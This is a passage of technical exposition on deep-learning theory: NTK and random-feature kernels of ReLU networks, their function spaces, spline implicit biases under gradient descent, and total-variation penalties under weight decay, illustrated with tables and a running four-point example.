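These are the step-function and ReLU kernels for Gaussian weights without biases, scaled to equal 1 when the inputs coincide. Let r_ℓ be the random-feature kernel of a network with ℓ hidden layers and N_ℓ its NTK. Starting from r₀ = N₀ = u, the recursion is

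r_ℓ = κ₁(r_(ℓ−1)), N_ℓ = N_(ℓ−1)·κ₀(r_(ℓ−1)) + r_ℓ.

In the formula for N_ℓ, the term r_ℓ comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it.

To see what depth does, look at nearly equal inputs, u = 1 − t with t small. There κ₁ is approximately 1 − t, so applying it repeatedly still gives about 1 − t. The other function, κ₀, is approximately 1 − (√2/π)√t, and √t is proportional to the angle φ, so this is the kink again. Working through the recursion gives

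N_ℓ(1 − t) ≈ (ℓ + 1) − (√2/π)·(ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2)·√t.

Adding a layer enlarges the kink in the NTK without changing its type. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that the rate at which the eigenvalues decay depends only on the first non-smooth term in the kernel's expansion around the points where the inputs coincide or are opposite. Fully connected ReLU networks of every depth therefore have NTKs with the same decay rate and function space, apart from one exception for networks without biases.

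The NTK shares this space with the much older Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which has the same kind of kink. Geifman and colleagues proved this on the sphere for one hidden layer, and showed that the NTK's space for deeper networks is at least as large. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, completed the proof for every depth.

They write both kernels as power series in u = x·x′. Each power u^j is a kernel, and so is any sum of these powers with non-negative coefficients. The coefficients of both series shrink like j^(−3/2), so subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel leaves a kernel. Every function in the NTK's space is therefore also in the Laplace kernel's.

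### When biases matter

The exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no biases. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, such a network is a linear function plus an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. Its NTK has the same restriction, so on the circle the kernel's eigenvalues are zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. For example, the network cannot learn cos 3θ at all, because this function changes sign between opposite points and is not linear.

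Trained biases remove the restriction, even if they start at zero. The theorems by Geifman and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are for this setting. For the random-feature kernel, the biases must start at random values, because they are not trained and a bias that stays at zero has no effect. A second hidden layer also removes the restriction without any biases, if the activation function is neither even nor odd. The tanh function is odd, so a tanh network of any depth without biases produces only odd functions in this limit.

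Random biases also explain why the theorem by El Khoury and colleagues holds despite the missing frequencies. A bias works like an extra input coordinate equal to 1, so after rescaling to unit length every input lies on the upper half of a sphere. No two points there are opposite each other, so any function on that half extends to an even function on the whole sphere.

### Other activation functions

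Holzmüller and Schölpple's random-feature result has a counterpart for the NTK. Let s again be the order of the lowest derivative of the activation function σ that jumps at zero. The NTK includes a kernel built from σ′, which has its jump one derivative earlier than σ, so the NTK's Sobolev order on the sphere is d/2 + s − ½, one less than that of the random-feature kernel. A step function has no NTK, since its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump.

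| Activation | s | NTK space | Random-feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | H^((d + 1)/2) | H^((d + 3)/2) |
| ELU, α ≠ 1 | 1 | H^((d + 1)/2) | H^((d + 3)/2) |
| ELU, α = 1 | 2 | H^((d + 3)/2) | H^((d + 5)/2) |
| GELU | ∞ | inside every Sobolev space | inside every Sobolev space |
| tanh | ∞ | inside every Sobolev space | inside every Sobolev space |

The table assumes random biases. ELU is x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope jumps at zero unless α = 1. Setting α = 1 makes the functions in the NTK's space one order smoother, and the space is then the same as the random-feature space of a ReLU network.

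Since the spaces for GELU and tanh contain every polynomial, these networks can still approximate any continuous function on the sphere. It is unclear whether depth changes the space for these activations, because the precise results cover only one hidden layer. For finite s ≥ 1, depth does not change the space, as with the ReLU.

Depth does matter for polynomial activations. If the activation has degree p, the NTK space of a network with ℓ hidden layers consists of polynomials of degree up to p^ℓ. For example, squaring units give polynomials of degree up to 2 with one hidden layer and up to 8 with three.

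### What equal spaces leave open

If two kernels have the same function space, their norms agree up to constant factors, but these factors can be large and depend on depth. In the expansion of N_ℓ, the kink grows like ℓ², while the kernel's value at coinciding inputs grows like ℓ. Dividing the kernel by this value gives a kink the same size as that of a Laplace kernel with c = ℓ/(2π). A deeper network therefore has a more sharply peaked kernel, so each data point influences a smaller neighbourhood.

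Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same factor would not affect the ridgeless fit, and in ridge regression it would only rescale λ. But the theorems establish the decay rate only for high frequencies, and a fit to a limited number of points depends heavily on the low ones. Geifman and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the NTK and the Laplace kernel differ even after shifting and scaling. They measured how fast the eigenvalues of both kernels fall with frequency, using the NTK of a six-layer network. The exponent was −1.94 for both kernels on the circle and −2.75 for both on the two-dimensional sphere, compared with limiting values of −2 and −3.

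Bietti and Bach tested how much the remaining differences matter on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They ran kernel ridge regression on 50,000 training images and chose λ using 10,000 others.

| Kernel | MNIST accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NTK, 1 hidden layer | 98.49 | 90.65 |
| NTK, 4 hidden layers | 98.46 | 90.50 |
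| Random-feature, 1 hidden layer | 98.60 | 90.75 |
| Random-feature, 4 hidden layers | 98.65 | 90.88 |
| Laplace, c = 1 | 98.39 | 90.38 |

Depth changes the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The random-feature kernels do slightly better than the NTK although their function space is smaller. Bietti and Bach take this as a sign that the true function is smooth in these problems. The equality holds only at infinite width. In one of their synthetic experiments, with about √n random units, one random ReLU layer predicted better than two.

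A function can also belong to the space and have a very large norm. Ganguli and Constantinescu describe a triangle wave with 2^(L − 1) peaks, which a network of L hidden layers with two ReLU units each can produce exactly. The wave belongs to H¹ for every L, and hence to the NTK's space on the circle, but each extra layer doubles its slope and so quadruples its squared norm. With L = 10 the wave has 512 peaks and a squared norm about 260,000 times that of a single peak. Using the NTK of a deeper network reduces the squared norm only in proportion to the square of the depth, so a kernel ten times as deep reduces it by a factor of about 100.

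## Which function gradient descent selects

The neural tangent kernel gives the trained function as k(x, X)K⁻¹y. This formula can be evaluated anywhere, but it does not show the curve's shape between data points. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, Jin and Montúfar found the corresponding penalty. They prove that a wide ReLU network trained without weight decay ends close to a spline, whose shape depends on the distribution of the starting weights.

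### The theorem for one input

The network is f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼx + bⱼ)₊ + b₀, with m hidden units and no factor in front of the sum. The hidden weights and biases start at a size that does not depend on m, and the output weights start at about 1/√m. All parameters have the same learning rate, proportional to 1/m. This is the standard parametrisation.

Let f₀ be the network's function before training. Among the functions that pass through all the data points, let g be the one that minimises

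∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where the weight function ζ depends only on the distribution of the starting hidden weights and biases. The integral covers the part of the data's range where ζ is positive. If the network is wide enough and the step size small enough, gradient descent reaches zero training error. With high probability over the random start, the trained function then differs from g by at most order 1/√m. The theorem has one condition, which is that a suitable straight line has to come off the data before training.

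Since f₀ has kinks, f₀″ is a collection of spikes. Only the difference g − f₀ needs an ordinary second derivative, so g keeps the kinks of f₀ and adds a smooth correction, a spline through the residuals yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ). With a mirrored initialisation, f₀ is zero and g is itself a spline through the data.

### From least movement to least curvature

The proof starts from the linearisation described earlier: at every moment of training, the network stays within order 1/√m of its first-order Taylor expansion.

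In the standard parametrisation, the output layer then dominates the kernel. The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is (wⱼx + bⱼ)₊, which is of order 1. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is either zero or vⱼx, which is of order 1/√m. The kernel sums products of these derivatives over all units, so the output weights contribute about m and the hidden weights about 1. Jin and Montúfar prove that freezing the hidden layer changes the outputs of the linearised network by at most order 1/m. In their experiment the difference shrank faster, like 1/m^(3/2).

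The model is now linear in the output weights. Each step of gradient descent changes these weights by a linear combination of n vectors, one per data point, each listing the hidden units' outputs at that point. By the orthogonality argument behind the representer theorem, gradient descent therefore ends at the interpolating weights closest to their initial values, which minimise Σⱼ (vⱼ − vⱼ(0))².

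To take the infinite-width limit, write γ = m(vⱼ − vⱼ(0)) for the rescaled change of a unit's output weight, and c = −b/w for the position of its kink. The change in the function, h = g − f₀, becomes an average over units,

h(x) = E[γ·(w(x − c))₊],

and the quantity to minimise becomes E[γ²].

Now differentiate twice. The second derivative of (w(x − c))₊ is a spike of mass |w| at c. If p is the density of the kinks, then

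h″(x) = p(x)·E[γ|w| given c = x].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, h″(x)² is at most p(x)² times E[γ² given c = x] times E[w² given c = x]. If we define

ζ(x) = p(x)·E[w² given c = x],

divide by ζ and integrate, we get ∫ h″²/ζ dx ≤ E[γ²]. The two sides are equal when γ = |w|h″(c)/ζ(c), so the smallest movement of the weights that produces the curvature h″ costs exactly ∫ h″²/ζ dx. The weight ζ is large where kinks are dense or where the units with kinks there are steep. In both cases small changes to the output weights can bend the curve a lot.

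### How the starting weights set the penalty

If w is uniform on [−a, a] and b is uniform on [−Ra, Ra], then ζ is constant for |x| ≤ R. With a mirrored start, the minimiser is then the natural cubic spline. The same holds if w is +1 or −1 and b is uniform on [−R, R]. For independent Gaussian weights and biases with variance 1,

ζ(x) = 2/(π(1 + x²)²).

| Starting hidden weights and biases | Penalty on squared curvature, up to a constant | Penalty at x = 2 relative to x = 0 |
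|---|---|---|
| w uniform on [−1, 1], b uniform on [−2, 2] | 1 for \|x\| ≤ 2 | 1 |
| both uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 for \|x\| ≤ 1, x⁴ beyond | 16 |
| both standard Gaussian | (1 + x²)² | 25 |

The factor of 25 is the product of two factors of 5. At x = 2 the kinks are a fifth as dense as at x = 0, and the units that have kinks there have a fifth of the mean squared hidden weight. The middle row of the table matters in practice because PyTorch, a widely used software library, by default draws weights and biases from the same symmetric uniform distribution. Bending is then penalised heavily at inputs well outside [−1, 1].

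In the running example, with the inputs centred on zero, the natural cubic spline equals 1.15 in the middle. Replacing the constant penalty weight with (1 + x²)² raises this to 1.20, because the curve does more of its bending near zero, where bending is penalised least. Shifting the inputs would change the fit again.

Jin and Montúfar also show that any positive penalty ρ(x) is possible if 1/ρ has a finite integral. It is enough to draw the kinks with density proportional to 1/ρ and the hidden weights independently of the kinks. They suggest looking at the data first and placing more kinks where the function seems to bend sharply, but they do not test this.

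The argument extends to some other activation functions. With squared ReLU units, for example, the penalty applies to the third derivative, as it does for the random-feature kernel, and the data are adjusted by a quadratic instead of a straight line.

### The straight line

The curvature h″ determines h only up to a straight line. As with the random-feature kernel, the network has to move its weights further to produce that line, so a curve with different curvature may need less total weight movement. This is why the theorem subtracts a line first.

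For the running example that line is the constant 1.8, which also appeared when we wrote the spline as a sum of cubed distances. A wide network with uniform biases trained on the shifted outputs −1.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −1.8 ends at the natural cubic spline through the original data, minus 1.8. But we had to know the spline to find this constant. Jin and Montúfar suggest subtracting the ordinary least-squares line instead, which here is the constant 0.5.

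Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove the need for any adjustment by working out the cost of the line. For hidden weights of ±1 and a symmetric bias distribution with density p, the change h minimises

∫ h″²/p dx + (h′(∞) + h′(−∞))² + (∫ h″|x| dx − 2h(0))²/E[b²].

With biases uniform on [−R, R], this is the norm found earlier for the random-feature kernel, including the coefficient 3/R². The table shows the fit for R = 1.5 when we add a constant to all four outputs, train, and then subtract the constant.

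| Constant added to every output | Value in the middle after subtracting it |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.979 |
| −1.8 | 1.15 (natural cubic spline) |
| −0.5 | 1.177 |
| 0 | 1.188 |
| 10 | 1.396 |

A smoothing spline would give the same value in every row. Liang and Montúfar trained networks with 4,860 hidden units on one data set moved to five heights and saw the same dependence on height. The curves turned upwards at both ends when the data lay above zero and downwards when the data lay below. They conclude that several earlier papers, including the one by Williams and colleagues, were wrong to describe the trained network as a cubic spline without mentioning the line.

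How much this matters depends on the data and on the range of the biases. In most of Jin and Montúfar's experiments, leaving out the adjustment changed the fit very little. But when they added 10x + 10 to the outputs of a five-point data set, the gap between network and spline stopped shrinking at about 1,280 units. In the running example, adding 10 to the outputs moves the middle value by 0.21 if R = 1.5 but by 0.02 if R = 3. Another remedy is to add a trainable line from input to output, with a much higher learning rate than the rest of the network. The line is then not penalised, and the network with uniform biases gives the natural cubic spline for any data.

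### Several inputs

With d inputs, a ReLU unit bends along a hyperplane, the set where w·x + b = 0. The penalty therefore measures bending across hyperplanes. It uses the Radon transform, which takes a function and a hyperplane and returns the integral of the function over that hyperplane. Jin and Montúfar apply it to

(−Δ)^((d + 1)/2)(g − f₀),

where (−Δ)^s is the operation that multiplies the Fourier transform by ‖ω‖^(2s). They square the result, divide by a weight ζ that depends on the hyperplane's direction and its distance from the origin, and integrate over all hyperplanes. With one input, the hyperplanes are points and the operator is minus the second derivative, so this is the penalty we already have.

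If w is uniform on the unit sphere and b is uniform on an interval that covers the data, ζ is constant. The penalty on h = g − f₀ then becomes, up to a constant, ∫ ‖ω‖^(d + 3)|ĥ(ω)|² dω. This is Duchon's penalty with derivatives of order (d + 3)/2, so gradient descent selects the polyharmonic spline built from the cubed distances ‖x − xᵢ‖³. As before, the theorem requires a linear adjustment of the data, and the network approaches this function at rate 1/√m. In an experiment with two inputs, the measured error fell at that rate.

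Gaussian weights have a much stronger effect with several inputs than with one. The weight ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + c²)^((d + 3)/2) for a hyperplane at distance c from the origin. The penalty for bending across a hyperplane at distance 2 is 25 times the penalty for one through the origin when d = 1, 125 times when d = 3, and about 35,000 times when d = 10.

### Stopping early

Before training ends, the network has not yet fitted the data exactly, and its function resembles a smoothing spline. Jin and Montúfar argue that after t steps with learning rate η/m it is close to the minimiser of

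Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ (g″ − f₀″)²/ζ dx, with λ = 1/(ηt).

This holds when the training loss is half the sum of squared errors. If the loss is an average over the n points, training is n times slower and λ is n times larger.

With u = κηt = κ/λ, where κ is a kernel eigenvalue, the two filters from the last section become 1 − exp(−u) for gradient descent and u/(1 + u) for the penalised fit.

| u | Gradient descent, 1 − exp(−u) | Penalised fit, u/(1 + u) |
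|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The argument relies on the two agreeing when u is very small or very large. The correspondence is approximate in between, where gradient descent always fits more, with the largest gap, 0.20, near u = 2.5. In an experiment with 2,000 hidden units, the path of the network during training and the path of the splines as λ decreased were close but not identical, and both ended at the same interpolating spline.

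In the running example, suppose ζ = 1 and a direct connection fits the line immediately. Stopping gradient descent at ηt = 10 keeps 98% of the arch pattern and 39% of the zigzag, whereas the smoothing spline with λ = 0.1 keeps 81% and 33%. Both suppress the zigzag more than the arch, but the network fits the arch almost completely.

### Changing the measure of distance

Gradient descent picks the interpolating weights nearest to the initial weights, as measured by the sum of squared changes. Mirror flow is a family of training methods that move the parameters at the rate −(∇²Φ)⁻¹∇L, where Φ is a convex function called the potential. In a linear model, mirror flow ends at the interpolating weights that are closest to the initial weights in a sense determined by Φ.

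Liang and Montúfar prove that, for a wide range of potentials, mirror descent trains an infinitely wide network to the same function as gradient descent. Each weight moves so little that every smooth potential is effectively quadratic near the weight's starting value.

The result changes if the potential magnifies each weight's movement by a factor of m. With the activation |z| instead of the ReLU, the trained function then minimises a penalty on h″ that need not be quadratic. A potential that grows quickly for large movements spreads the curvature more evenly, while one that grows slowly allows sharper bends in some places. Such penalties are generally not RKHS norms, even though the weights still barely move.

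### Why another theorem gives straight lines

A theorem by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, appears to contradict the cubic spline. They also train a wide ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, without weight decay. The inputs are evenly spaced on [0, 1] and the outputs contain Gaussian noise. For a sufficiently wide network trained for longer than a multiple of n² log n, they prove that the largest gap between the network and the straight-line joins is at most a constant times

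√(log n)/(n − 1)²,

with probability at least 1 − C/n for some constant C. In their experiments with between 100 and 1,000 points, the gap shrank like 1/n².

The two theorems apply to different parametrisations. Lai and colleagues use the NTK parametrisation, in which the output weights start at about 1 and a factor proportional to 1/√m multiplies the sum.

| | Standard parametrisation | NTK parametrisation |
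|---|---|---|
| Derivative with respect to an output weight | about 1 | about 1/√m |
| Derivative with respect to a hidden weight | about 1/√m | about 1/√m |
| Hidden layer's contribution to the kernel, relative to the output layer's | about 1/m | about 1 |
| Limiting kernel | random-feature kernel | full neural tangent kernel |
| Function space with one input | H² | H¹ |

Both networks can represent the same functions, but rescaling the output weights changes which solution is nearest to the start. Training the NTK parametrisation with one learning rate is equivalent to training the standard one with a hidden-layer rate m times the output-layer rate. Jin and Montúfar point out that their reduction to the output layer fails in the NTK parametrisation. Lai and colleagues prove that the kernel still stays close to the NTK throughout training, so the network remains a kernel method, with a different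 kernel. This contradicts Jin and Montúfar's description of the case as the adaptive regime, in which the kernel changes.

The kinks barely move in either case, but the NTK network can still have sharp corners at the data points. This is because, to first order, a small change to a hidden weight adds a step to the output at that unit's kink, and step features lead mainly to a penalty on h′², which allows corners. Changes to output weights add small kinks, which lead to a penalty on h″².

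The same kernel also explains why the pieces between the corners are almost straight. For the network of Lai and colleagues, write the trained function as f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ). Differentiating the kernel twice gives, between data points,

f″(x) = (4/π)·Σᵢ aᵢ|x − xᵢ| / (1 + x²)².

The sum is piecewise linear with kinks at the data points, like f. Its size is comparable to that of the outputs and does not grow as the points get closer together. Over a gap of width δ, a curve with curvature at most M stays within Mδ²/8 of its chord. Here δ = 1/(n − 1), and the largest of n Gaussian noise terms is of order √(log n), which gives the form of the bound.

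A cubic spline behaves differently, because its curvature grows like 1/δ² as the inputs move closer together with the outputs fixed. In the middle of the running example, the natural spline is 0.15 above the straight lines joining the data points, whatever the spacing. The NTK network is only 0.028 above them there when the inputs are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Intermediate learning rates give intermediate curves. The next table uses the running example in the standard parametrisation with a mirrored start, hidden weights of ±1 and biases uniform on [−1.5, 1.5]. The output weights start with variance 1/m.

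| Hidden-layer learning rate divided by output-layer rate | Value in the middle as m → ∞ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.188 |
| m/10 | 1.123 |
| m (equivalent to the NTK parametrisation) | 1.043 |
| 10m | 1.015 |

Straight-line interpolation would give exactly 1. So we can't tell which function a wide network trained by gradient descent will learn without also knowing the parametrisation and the learning rate of each layer.

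The starting scale of the weights also matters. Williams and colleagues show that, for each hidden unit, the squared output weight minus the squares of the hidden weight and bias stays constant under gradient flow, up to scaling. The unit's kink stays nearly fixed if this quantity is very negative and can move if it is very positive. In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) vary this quantity by starting the output weights at zero and multiplying the starting hidden weights and biases by a factor α. As α grows without bound, the fit becomes a smoothing spline, subject to the objection about the straight line. At intermediate α, they found that kinks gather near the data points and the fit is close to straight lines joining the points. The NTK network reaches nearly the same shape with its kinks almost fixed, so one cannot tell from the shape of a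 fitted curve whether the network's features changed during training.

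## Weight decay and total variation for networks with one input

In the kernel regime the kinks stay close to where the random start put them, so training can only reweight a nearly fixed set of features. Now suppose we add weight decay and give every weight the best value it can take. The network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ(wⱼx + bⱼ)₊ + b₀ then minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (vⱼ² + wⱼ²),

where the biases bⱼ and b₀ carry no penalty. With fixed hidden weights, a squared penalty on the output weights led to ∫ f″² dx. With all weights free it leads to ∫ |f″| dx.

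### Balancing each unit

Rescaling a unit leaves the function unchanged, and the unit's penalty ½(v² + w²) has its minimum, |v||w|, when the two weights have equal size. At a global minimum, the two weights of each unit therefore have equal size, and the total penalty is λ Σⱼ |vⱼ||wⱼ|. If we rescale again so that every hidden weight is +1 or −1, this becomes λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|, λ times the sum of the absolute output weights. Parhi traces the observation to work by Grandvalet in 1998.

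Suppose a unit has to change the slope of f by c. If its hidden weight is fixed at 1, its output weight must be c, and the penalty is c²/2. If both weights are free, the penalty is smallest when each has size √|c|, and it is then |c|. A slope change of 10 has a penalty of 50 in the first case and 10 in the second, while a slope change of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.00005 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

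### From units to the second derivative

Savarese and colleagues worked out what this penalty means for the function. With hidden weights of ±1, let p(u) and q(u) be the output weights of the units (x − u)₊ and (u − x)₊, as for the random-feature kernel, but now as densities that may include spikes. Then

f(x) = ∫ [p(u)(x − u)₊ + q(u)(u − x)₊] du + b₀,

and the network costs ∫ (|p| + |q|) du.

The second derivative of each unit is a spike of mass 1 at its kink, so f″ = p + q. The function therefore fixes the sum p + q, and only the difference r = p − q is left to choose. Even r has a fixed total. Far to the right only the first type is active and the slope is ∫ p du, while far to the left the slope is −∫ q du. Adding the two gives

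∫ r du = f′(∞) + f′(−∞).

For any two numbers, |p| + |q| is the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|, so the cost is ∫ max(|f″|, |r|) du. This cannot be less than ∫ |f″| du, nor less than |∫ r du|. Choosing r proportional to |f″| attains the larger of these two bounds. (If f is a straight line, |f″| is zero and we can place r at any single point.) The free output bias b₀ absorbs whatever constant is left over. The representation cost is therefore

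R(f) = max(∫ |f″| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|).

Savarese and colleagues find the best r with a Lagrange multiplier and arrive at the same formula.

The first term is the total variation of the slope, and the second penalises a straight-line trend. The first term is zero for the function x, but a network has to build x as x₊ − (−x)₊, which has a penalty of 2. The second term can change the fit. Given only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line has a penalty of 2 and x₊ has a penalty of 1, so weight decay favours x₊, which has a kink at the first point.

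*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that the second term matters only with very few points or an extreme slope. On the four points of the running example, adding a trend cx to the outputs does not change the cost unless |c| exceeds 1. Many papers remove the second term by giving the network an unpenalised straight line from input to output, called a skip connection. The cost is then ∫ |f″| dx.

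### Why about n units are enough

With weight decay on all the weights, a network of finite width reaches the infinite-width minimum exactly, whereas the random-feature network only approaches its limit as the width grows.

A very wide network with hidden weights of ±1 and total penalty B = Σⱼ |vⱼ| can be reduced to at most n + 1 hidden units without changing the training objective. Each unit has a list of n outputs, one per data point. Apart from the constant b₀, the network's n predictions are B times a weighted average of these lists, with a list's signs reversed where vⱼ is negative. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. We can therefore keep at most n + 1 units and adjust their output weights to get the same predictions with the same penalty, though the function may change between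 the data points.

With one input and a skip connection, a width of n − 2 suffices. Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines minimises ∫ |f″| dx among all functions that take the given values at the data, and the resulting function has kinks only at the n − 2 inner points. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives n − (d + 1) as a sufficient width for d inputs, which equals n − 2 when d = 1.

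### The four points

Any curve through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0) has an average slope of 1 between the first two points and −1 between the last two. Its slope must therefore fall by at least 2, and no network that fits the data can cost less than that. Two networks with a cost of exactly 2 are

1 − (1 − x)₊ − (x − 2)₊ and 1.5 − (1.5 − x)₊ − (x − 1.5)₊.

The first is the straight-line joins and the second is the tent.

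The table also includes a curve with a rounded top. It has slope 1 up to x = 1, follows the arc 1 + (x − 1)(2 − x) from x = 1 to x = 2, and has slope −1 after that. All the curves continue as straight lines beyond the data.

| Curve | Value at x = 1.5 | ∫ f″² dx | ∫ \|f″\| dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line joins | 1 | infinite | 2 |
| Parabola x(3 − x)/2 | 1.125 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural cubic spline | 1.15 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
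| Rounded top | 1.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Tent | 1.5 | infinite | 2 |

The natural cubic spline scores 2.4 in both columns by coincidence. The total variation of its slope is larger than necessary because the slope starts at 1.2, steeper than the data require, and so falls further. The minimisers are exactly the curves whose slope is 1 up to x = 1, never rises between 1 and 2, and is −1 from there on. Between 1 and 2, a minimiser can be any concave curve between the joins and the tent.

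Such a tie cannot occur with a Hilbert-space norm, because if two different functions fit the data and have the same norm, their average also fits and has a strictly smaller norm. The total-variation penalty, by contrast, is 2 for the joins, the tent and their average.

### When the minimiser is unique

Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, and Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describe every minimiser for any data set when the network has a skip connection. The minimisers depend on how the slope changes at each inner data point when neighbouring points are joined by straight lines. Between two neighbouring points where these changes have opposite signs, or where either is zero, every minimiser follows the straight line. If both changes are negative, the minimiser can be any suitable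 concave curve inside a triangle whose base is the line between the two points and whose other sides extend the neighbouring lines until they meet. If both are positive, the curve is convex and the triangle lies below the base.

The minimiser is therefore unique only if no two neighbouring slope changes have the same sign. This always holds with three data points but rarely with many. If the outputs are pure Gaussian noise at evenly spaced inputs, neighbouring slope changes share a sign about 27% of the time, so a large data set almost certainly has several ambiguous intervals. If the outputs are exact samples of a smooth convex function, every interval except the first and last is ambiguous, although the triangles are very flat.

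Although the minimiser may not be unique, Hanin proves that no minimiser is steeper anywhere than the steepest line segment joining neighbouring data points. If the data are noise-free values of a function that changes at a rate of at most L, sampled at inputs spaced 1/n apart on [0, 1], then every minimiser is within 2L/n of that function. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor without knowing more about the function.

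Debarre and colleagues show that when λ is positive, all minimisers of the penalised problem agree at every xᵢ, and that a standard problem with n unknowns gives the common values. The minimisers can still differ between the points, and the paper also finds those with the fewest kinks. A run of k consecutive slope changes with the same sign needs only k/2 kinks, rounded up. The four points have a run of two, so one kink is enough, as in the tent. The paper's algorithm constructs a solution with the fewest kinks from the fitted values in time proportional to n.

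### Squared and absolute penalties

Suppose the slope has to fall by 2, and k units with neighbouring kinks each contribute an equal part of the change. Each output weight then has size 2/k, so the absolute values sum to 2 for every k, while the squares sum to 4/k. With fixed hidden weights, a squared penalty therefore spreads a bend over as many units as possible, which gives a smooth curve with no single visible kink. Spreading the bend doesn't lower an absolute penalty, so the solution can have a few large kinks.

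| Function | ∫ f″² dx | ∫ \|f″\| dx |
|---|---|---|
| Single ReLU unit x₊ | infinite | 1 |
| The same bend, rounded off over a width of 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Slight waves: f″ follows a sine between −0.01 and 0.01 over a length of 100 | 0.005 | 0.64 |

The cubic-spline penalty rules out the single unit but is very small for the waves. Total variation gives the two much closer values, which makes it useful for estimating functions that bend sharply in a few places and are nearly straight elsewhere.

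The two penalties also shrink the data differently. In the running example, the smoothing spline multiplies the arch pattern (−1, 1, 1, −1) by 1/(1 + 2.4λ), which never reaches zero. Under weight decay, an arch of height A has penalty 4A. The arch in the data has height ½, so we minimise 4(½ − A)² + 4λA, which gives A = (1 − λ)/2 for λ < 1. For λ ≥ 1 the arch disappears and the fit is the horizontal line at ½. When λ < 1, weight decay subtracts λ/2 from the arch's height, and it would subtract the same amount if we doubled all the outputs, so the fitted arch would more than double in height. The method is therefore not linear in the data, and no fixed kernel can reproduce it.

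Statisticians used this penalty before anyone connected it with neural networks. Fisher and Jerome studied the interpolation problem in 1975, and Mammen and van de Geer introduced the penalised fits in 1997, calling them locally adaptive regression splines.

The absolute penalty depends on the network having a single output. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) studies networks with several outputs that share their hidden units. For these networks, balancing gives a penalty equal to the sum of the lengths of the output weight vectors. Two kinks can merge without increasing this penalty only if their vectors point in the same direction, and for almost all data they do not.

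For example, we can add a second output to the four points, with the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The slope changes of the straight-line joins are then the vectors (−1, 0) at x = 1 and (−1, 1) at x = 2, and their total length is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If we use the tent for the first output instead, the vectors are (−2, 0) and (0, 1), and the total length is 3. The straight-line joins become the only minimiser for both outputs, even if the two outputs are unrelated. Between the first and last data points, they also minimise ∫ f′² dx, so each output agrees there with a kernel method.

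### Penalising the biases

With free biases a kink costs the same wherever it lies, which is why the network can merge two kinks into one, or split one into many, at no cost. Including the biases in the weight decay changes this. For a unit with its kink at u = −b/w, the balancing argument gives

½(v² + w² + b²) ≥ |v|√(w² + b²) = |v||w|√(1 + u²).

A kink now adds more to the representation cost the further it is from zero. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with a skip connection, this cost is exactly ∫ √(1 + x²)|f″| dx. Since √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, replacing two kinks of the same sign by one at their weighted average position always lowers the cost. This is why the tent has a lower cost than the joins, but the size of the reduction depends on where the data lie.

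| Inputs of the four points | Cost of the joins | Cost of the tent |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 2.236 | 2.000 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3.650 | 3.606 |
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | about 203 | lower by less than a millionth |

In the last row the minimiser is still unique in theory, but no practical training run would detect the difference.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is unique for every data set and has at most n − 1 kinks. It has the fewest kinks possible if the joins contain no convex or concave stretch of six or more data points. Otherwise it may have more, as they show with a counterexample.

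Free and penalised biases differ in the same way for classification. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, require f to be at least 1 at points labelled +1 and at most −1 at points labelled −1. When the labels switch at least three times and the inputs satisfy a mild condition on their signs, there are generally infinitely many minimisers if the biases are free, but only one if they are penalised. This minimiser has one kink in each run of equal labels except the first and last, which is the fewest kinks any solution can have.

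Practitioners often exclude biases from weight decay, so the theory with unpenalised biases matches their training objective. Boursier and Flammarion argue that it may not match the function that training produces. Gradient methods update biases and weights in the same way, so training may keep the biases small even when the penalty excludes them.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

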